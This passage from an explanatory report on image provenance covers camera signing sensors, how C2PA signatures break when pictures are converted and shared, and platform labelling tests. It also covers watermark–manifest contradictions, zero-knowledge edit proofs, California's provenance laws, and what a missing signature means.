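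The paper does imply that plausible noise is poor evidence by itself. A newsroom that receives an unsigned JPEG can't conclude much from camera-like grain in it. Noise is still useful as a second check behind a signature, because a forger would have to steal a key and also imitate the sensor it came from. But the forger may own that sensor and can study its noise pattern, so imitating it will probably get easier as camera simulations improve.

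### Other places to put the signature

ETH Zurich's sensor also signs on the chip. Capture, an Australian photography magazine, reports that the chip creates a signature at the moment of recording, and that a public register can store the signature for anyone to compare with the file. The researchers have filed a patent and are trying to make the chip cheap enough for mass production.

A public register would remove the dependence on one company's signing service, but developed pictures would still be hard to verify because ordinary processing changes the file just as tampering does. A viewer would need the original readings or some trusted way to connect them to the finished picture. Capture also states that the signature proves the exact time of capture, but a chip can only sign the time it has been given, and an entry in the register shows only the latest date by which the signature existed.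 The report adds that a forger would have to physically hack the chip, but a forger could photograph a screen instead.

The Caim 1 is a camera for photographers and filmmakers, still in development in November 2026. Templado (2026), in *Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine*, describes a built-in security chip and a "physical receipt" for footage. A security chip differs from a signing sensor. If the chip receives the picture from the camera's processor, a forger can still attack the link and the software that the picture passes through before it reaches the chip.

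The MIPI Alliance's camera security specifications protect the link between the sensor and the processor. The sensor attaches a code to its data, and the processor checks the code with a secret that both share. This suits a car, where the computer that receives the data is also the one that relies on it. A photograph has to be verifiable by people who don't have the secret, so the camera must still develop the picture and add a public-key signature after the protected link ends.

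| Design | Where the signature is made | Status | What outsiders have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Reference Image | In the sensor, then again by Apple after development | On sale since September 2026 | No published test of the signing; a flaw found in the servers before launch and jailbreaks of the phone after it |
| ETH Zurich sensor | In the sensor | Prototype | No published test |
| Caim 1 | In the camera, apparently in a separate security chip | In development | No published test |
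| MIPI camera security | No public signature; the sensor adds a code that the processor checks | Published specifications | No published test on a camera that signs photographs |

A camera maker could adopt the MIPI specifications to stop a forger from replacing data on the link, and would not need to build a server system like Apple's. It would still have to prevent the operating system from accessing the picture until the camera had signed it.

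## What happens to signatures when pictures are converted and shared

Even if a camera protects its key, the signature still has to reach the viewer, and most pictures pass through software that changes the file. A website makes a smaller copy for phones, a messaging app compresses the picture to save data, and an editor crops it.

### Why a harmless conversion breaks the hash

C2PA's hard binding is a hash of the file. A compressor saves space by storing rounder numbers. If four neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 117, 121, 119 and 123, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the compressor rounds each to the nearest multiple of 4, they become 116, 120, 120 and 124. Each value has changed by 1, which nobody could see. JPEG rounds the strength of patterns across small blocks of the picture, not single pixels, but the effect is similar.

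A toy hash multiplies each pixel value by its position in the row, adds up the results and keeps the last two digits. The original row gives 117 + 2×121 + 3×119 + 4×123 = 1,208, so its hash is 08. The compressed row gives 1,212, so its hash is 12. Halving the width by averaging each pair of pixels leaves 119 and 121, which give 361 and a hash of 61. Both copies fail the signature check because the camera signed 08.

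SHA-256 gives an unrelated hash after any change, so a validator can detect that two files differ but not by how much. A recompressed photograph fails validation in the same way as one from which somebody has removed a person. Even a conversion that preserves every pixel will make validation fail if it changes the bytes that the hash covers.

### Broken, removed and replaced signatures

If the converting software leaves the old manifest in the new file, the validator finds a broken signature because the manifest's hash does not match the picture. The manifest is authentic, but the mismatch looks like tampering to a viewer.

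More often the software drops the manifest, and the picture looks the same as one from a camera that never signed anything.

An editing program or a platform can also sign the new version with its own key. The file then passes validation again, but the signature now belongs to the editor or platform, and the viewer has to trust that signer's account of the picture's history. Google Photos displays these histories, which may list several companies, with the latest signer first. Datta, Chen and Boneh object in *VerITAS* that this breaks the direct link between camera and reader. They also point out that open-source editing programs usually cannot protect a signing key.

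In *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, only 15 of the 6,845 images checked by July 2026 had manifests (0.22 percent). The images came from websites, many of them news sites. Thirteen of the manifests were valid and one had expired. The last had a good signature, but its image had changed since signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes a file.

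None of the 15 carried a camera maker's signature. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and Canva two, and the other four were IPTC's own. The sample wasn't random. If it had been, finding no camera signatures in 6,845 images would suggest that fewer than about one in 2,300 online pictures has one. The sample would have to be very unrepresentative for camera signatures to be common online.

### What platforms keep and what they show

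For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), Washington Post reporters posted one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms with the default settings. They had first confirmed that the file had Content Credentials identifying it as AI-made. All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube displayed any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

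Later tests used more files but mostly measured whether the platform added its own label to AI-made material. A platform can read a manifest at upload, add a label and then discard the manifest, so a high labelling rate does not mean that provenance data survives.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms over three weeks in 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new files. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The results depended partly on the upload device and the generator. IPTC noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI's models, whereas Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content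 Credentials to its own generator's output.

The most recent test took place on 21 September 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. YouTube received only the 8 videos, so there were 59 uploads in total. A day later, 36 had labels: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube.

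Instagram's rate seems to have improved a lot since March. But the two tests used different files, and with 17 uploads, a single file changes the rate by about six percentage points. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, although both had Content Credentials. TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee two months earlier, when C2PA (2026) praised its "deep Content Credentials implementation experience".

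Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded what they could from each platform. Most of the original provenance signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. TikTok had consistently added a C2PA-signed record of its own label, so someone who downloads the file can learn what TikTok concluded but not what the generator originally declared. Some of the YouTube downloads also had C2PA data, but the researchers got those through the creator's account, not as ordinary viewers.

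| Test | Date | Platforms | AI-made material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | 8 | 1 video | All removed the credentials; 1 showed a notice |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 5 | 516 posts | 33% labelled |
| Indicator | March 2026 | 5 | Over 200 files | 14% to 67% labelled, depending on platform |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 4 | 17 files, 59 uploads | 61% labelled; most original signals removed |

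All four tests used AI-made material, and none included a photograph signed by a camera. The findings about removal probably apply to such photographs too, because a platform that discards metadata while re-encoding has no obvious reason to keep a camera's signature. The labelling rates can't be applied to them, because a platform may look for a declaration that AI made a picture and ignore one that a camera took it. YouTube does read camera declarations at least sometimes, since it gave Buchanan's forged video a "captured with a camera" label.

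### Finding a lost manifest by the picture's appearance

A soft binding links a picture to its manifest in a way that should survive conversion. One kind is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that software can read as an identification number. The other is a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the picture's general appearance, so the signer does not have to change the pixels. Both require someone to keep a copy of the manifest on a server.

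When a file arrives without a manifest, the validator reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint, and the server looks for a matching stored manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds a step that compares the hash of the received file with the hash in the recovered manifest. A converted copy will fail that comparison. The viewer then knows that a very similar signed picture exists, which is useful but much weaker than knowing that this picture is unchanged.

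The four pixels can show how a fingerprint works and how it fails. The fingerprint has a 1 for every pixel brighter than the row's average and a 0 for the rest.

| Picture | Pixel values | Toy hash | Toy fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's original | 117, 121, 119, 123 | 08 | 0101 |
| Recompressed copy | 116, 120, 120, 124 | 12 | 0001 |
| Unrelated picture | 20, 90, 30, 200 | 90 | 0101 |

The copy's fingerprint differs from the original's in one place, so a server that accepts one difference will find the right manifest. But the unrelated picture, which has far stronger contrast, has the same fingerprint as the original, so the server would attach the camera's manifest to it.

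Real fingerprints are longer, which makes accidental matches rarer, but real collections are also enormous. With 64-bit fingerprints and a tolerance of 10 differing bits, two random codes match about once in 100 million comparisons, so a server holding a billion pictures would return about ten wrong matches per search. If it tolerated only 5 differing bits, it would return a wrong match about once in 2,200 searches, but it would also miss more heavily compressed copies. Actual photographs produce more wrong matches than random codes because they resemble one another. Skies are usually brighter than the ground, and two photographers standing side by side take nearly the same picture.

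Deliberate alteration is a bigger worry. Removing a small object from a signed photograph hardly changes its appearance, so the altered version may well lead back to the genuine manifest. C2PA also acknowledges that people can craft pictures to match. A careful service would therefore show the signed original beside the copy so that viewers could compare them. Apple's separate reference image serves the same purpose. If a service displayed only the recovered camera name and date, viewers could mistake an altered or crafted picture for the original.

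The chance of an accidental match is negligible when a watermark carries a long identification number. However, researchers have removed watermarks from pictures and have also transferred them from one picture to another.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Many AI generators add a watermark that identifies their output as synthetic. C2PA validators don't check for this watermark, and watermark detectors don't read manifests. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026), by Nemecek and three colleagues, examines cases where the manifest and the watermark contradict each other, and calls such a contradiction an Integrity Clash.

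The researchers generated 500 images and put the same kind of watermark in most of their test versions. Some versions had no manifest, some had a manifest declaring that the image was AI-generated, and some had a manifest describing only a human edit. C2PA does not require signers to declare that a picture came from AI, so the manifest that mentioned only a human edit was as valid as the one that declared AI generation. The researchers also compressed, cropped or degraded copies of the images, as happens when people share pictures, before attaching the misleading manifest. The full test set had seven groups of 500, or 3,500 test cases.

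Every misleading manifest passed the cryptographic check, even though the watermark still identified the picture as synthetic. On the public Content Credentials checking site, the same image appeared as AI-made with the accurate manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one. The site displayed a warning that it did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A certificate from an established company would have removed that warning.

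The remedy is to run both checks and compare the answers:

| | No AI watermark | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | No evidence either way | Probably AI-made |
| Valid manifest that declares AI | Manifest is the only evidence | The two agree |
| Valid manifest that does not declare AI | Manifest is the only evidence | Contradiction |

This joint check sorted all 3,500 cases correctly, but the researchers defined the groups by the same two signals that the check reads, so the score mainly shows that the watermark survived. The detector required 75 percent of the watermark's 256 bits to match, and it recovered at least 90 percent from every marked image, including the degraded ones. An unmarked picture should match about 128 bits by chance. The required 192 is eight standard deviations above that, so chance alone should practically never cause a false alarm.

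Nemecek and colleagues tested only one watermark, a strong one from Meta, and accept that a weaker one might not survive sharing. The misleading manifest would then be the only remaining signal. The check also fails if the generator adds no watermark. An earlier survey that they cite found adequate watermarking in only 38 percent of AI image generators. That share should rise in Europe, where the AI Act has required machine-readable marks since August 2026, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. But a capable forger can run a generator that does not comply.

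A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is wrong. The researchers call the contradictory pictures "authenticated fakes", which is accurate in their experiment because it was designed to produce them. Elsewhere, someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could create the same contradiction by transferring an AI watermark onto it, provided the manifest was attached or recovered afterwards. An editor who finds a contradiction should therefore investigate before deciding whether the picture is real.

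### Proving that an edit was harmless

Viewers have to trust the editor if the picture is re-signed, or rely on resemblance if it is looked up. Cryptographers have been working on a third method, in which the editor publishes a mathematical proof that the visible picture was made from a signed original using only permitted changes.

Let *x* be the published picture and *f* the edit, for example a crop followed by a reduction in size. The editor has the original *w* and the camera's signature *s*, and proves that

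*f*(*w*) = *x* and Verify(public key, H(*w*), *s*) succeeds.

The proof is zero-knowledge, so the reader learns that such a *w* and *s* exist but nothing else about them. This matters if the editor cropped out a witness or blurred a child's face. The reader does not have to trust the editor, the editing program or the publisher, because nobody can feasibly construct a valid proof without a properly signed original.

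Naveh and Tromer built the first such system, PhotoProof, in 2016. It showed that the idea worked, but generating a proof took too long to be practical. Kang and colleagues later made the process about 100 times faster, though their largest picture had only 0.9 megapixels. The Sony and Leica cameras that sign photographs take pictures of about 33 megapixels.

VerITAS (Datta and colleagues, 2024) was the first system to handle pictures of about 90 megabytes. The hash is harder to prove than the edit, because the proof has to cover the hashing of the entire original. SHA-256 is extremely inefficient to prove, so VerITAS replaces it with a hash built from simpler arithmetic.

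| System | Largest picture | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerITAS, signed by a camera | 30 megapixels | Under 1 hour, about $2.42 of computing | About 2 seconds |
| VerITAS, signed by a powerful computer | 30 megapixels | Under 5 minutes, about $0.09 of computing | About 2 seconds |

Signing with the faster version takes more memory and processing power than a camera is likely to have. This version suits a company such as OpenAI, which can sign generated pictures in a data centre.

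An hour and a few dollars would be acceptable for a newspaper's front-page photograph, but not for every picture on a social platform. At $2.42 each, proofs for ten million daily uploads would cost $24 million a day, and every size in which the platform serves a picture would need its own proof. The camera would also have to use the new hash when it signs, so VerITAS doesn't work for photographs that existing cameras have signed with SHA-256.

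Some edits, such as cropping, can be handled with less computation. A redactable signature lets anyone delete parts of a signed picture and derive a valid signature for the rest. It does not work for blurring or resizing, and the camera cannot sign a smaller version in advance because the publisher chooses the size later.

These proofs can't show whether an edit was fair. A crop can have a valid proof and still remove the person who started a fight, so somebody has to decide which edits to permit. The Associated Press has published a list of edits it accepts, and a proof could show that an editor made only the mechanical ones.

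### What California will require

Proofs and look-up services help cope with platforms that discard manifests. California has started to regulate the platforms and the cameras themselves. Assembly Bill 853, a 2025 amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act, gives large online platforms new duties from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), large platforms are those with more than 2 million monthly users, including social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines.

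An analysis by the California Legislature lists the main duties. A platform must detect provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard. It must tell users whether there are reliable data showing that a picture came from an AI system or a capture device, and let them inspect the data. For a platform that now deletes manifests at upload, the duty to allow inspection matters most, because users can inspect a manifest only if the platform keeps it, either in the file or on its own servers.

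The requirements for makers of cameras and phones start a year later, and cover devices first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028, according to the statute as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.3.3* (2026). Makers must offer a hidden disclosure that gives the maker, the device and version, and the date and time of capture, and must embed it by default. Both requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted specifications. The disclosure need not include evidence that the pixels came from the sensor, so a maker could comply with a design as exposed as the Pixel's.

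TechInformed reports a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. A large platform could easily afford this if a whole day's failure counts as one violation, but the total would be very large if every picture counts as one.

California amended the act again on 30 September 2026 with Senate Bill 1000, which took effect at once. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes mainly new obligations for companies that provide AI generators. The companies' hidden disclosures must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and must follow or work with recognised industry standards. A C2PA manifest on its own would hardly meet the first condition, since any screenshot removes it. Companies will therefore probably combine manifests with watermarks, which would make the joint check more useful.

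Even if every platform complies in January, the rule for cameras will take years to have much effect, because it leaves out models introduced before 2028 and people keep cameras for a long time.

### What a missing signature means

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence "when present and silent when absent". If a signature is lost in transit, an honest photographer loses the evidence that the camera was supposed to provide. A forger is at no disadvantage when posting an unsigned fake, because most genuine pictures are unsigned too.

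By contrast, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* argued in June 2025 that once all real pictures have the tag, nobody should trust one without it. Forgers would then gain nothing by removing manifests. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) agrees that checkers could deter removal only by treating a missing record as suspicious, which would require everyone to attach provenance to all content.

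How suspicious a missing signature should look depends on two shares. Let *a* be the share of genuine pictures that a camera signs, and *k* the share of those signatures that reach the viewer intact. If no fakes are signed, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

1 / (1 − *ak*).

The next table assumes that 10 percent of all the pictures a viewer sees are fake.

| Genuine pictures signed (*a*) | Signatures that survive (*k*) | Odds multiplied by | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
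|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.005 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.33 | 13% |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 100% | 99% | 100 | 92% |

The first row probably overstates how many pictures carry signatures today, and even there a missing signature is useless as evidence. In the third row, an unsigned picture would still be more likely genuine than fake even if every camera in the world signed every picture, because platforms would lose half the signatures. PetaPixel's rule works only in the last row, and only as long as forgers can't get signatures. Under those conditions, forgers would have a strong reason to photograph a screen with a signing camera, and each signed fake would make the absence of a signature less informative.

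Camera makers said they were waiting for publishers to adopt Content Credentials, and publishers were waiting for camera makers, which is part of the reason the last row is hard to reach. PetaPixel tried a browser extension that displays the credentials and found it mostly useless after two weeks, because almost no published photographs had any. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added them only to pictures with AI edits.

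A strict rule would also punish people who have good reasons not to sign, such as photographers with older cameras and witnesses who remove a manifest because the time and place might identify them. It would give officials an excuse to dismiss an authentic picture of police violence.

Someone who receives files directly can reasonably ask for more. A picture desk controls both *a* and *k* if it issues its photographers with signing cameras and takes the original files through its own upload system. An editor there should ask why a picture has arrived without a signature, but would have no grounds to ask this if the same picture appeared on a social feed.
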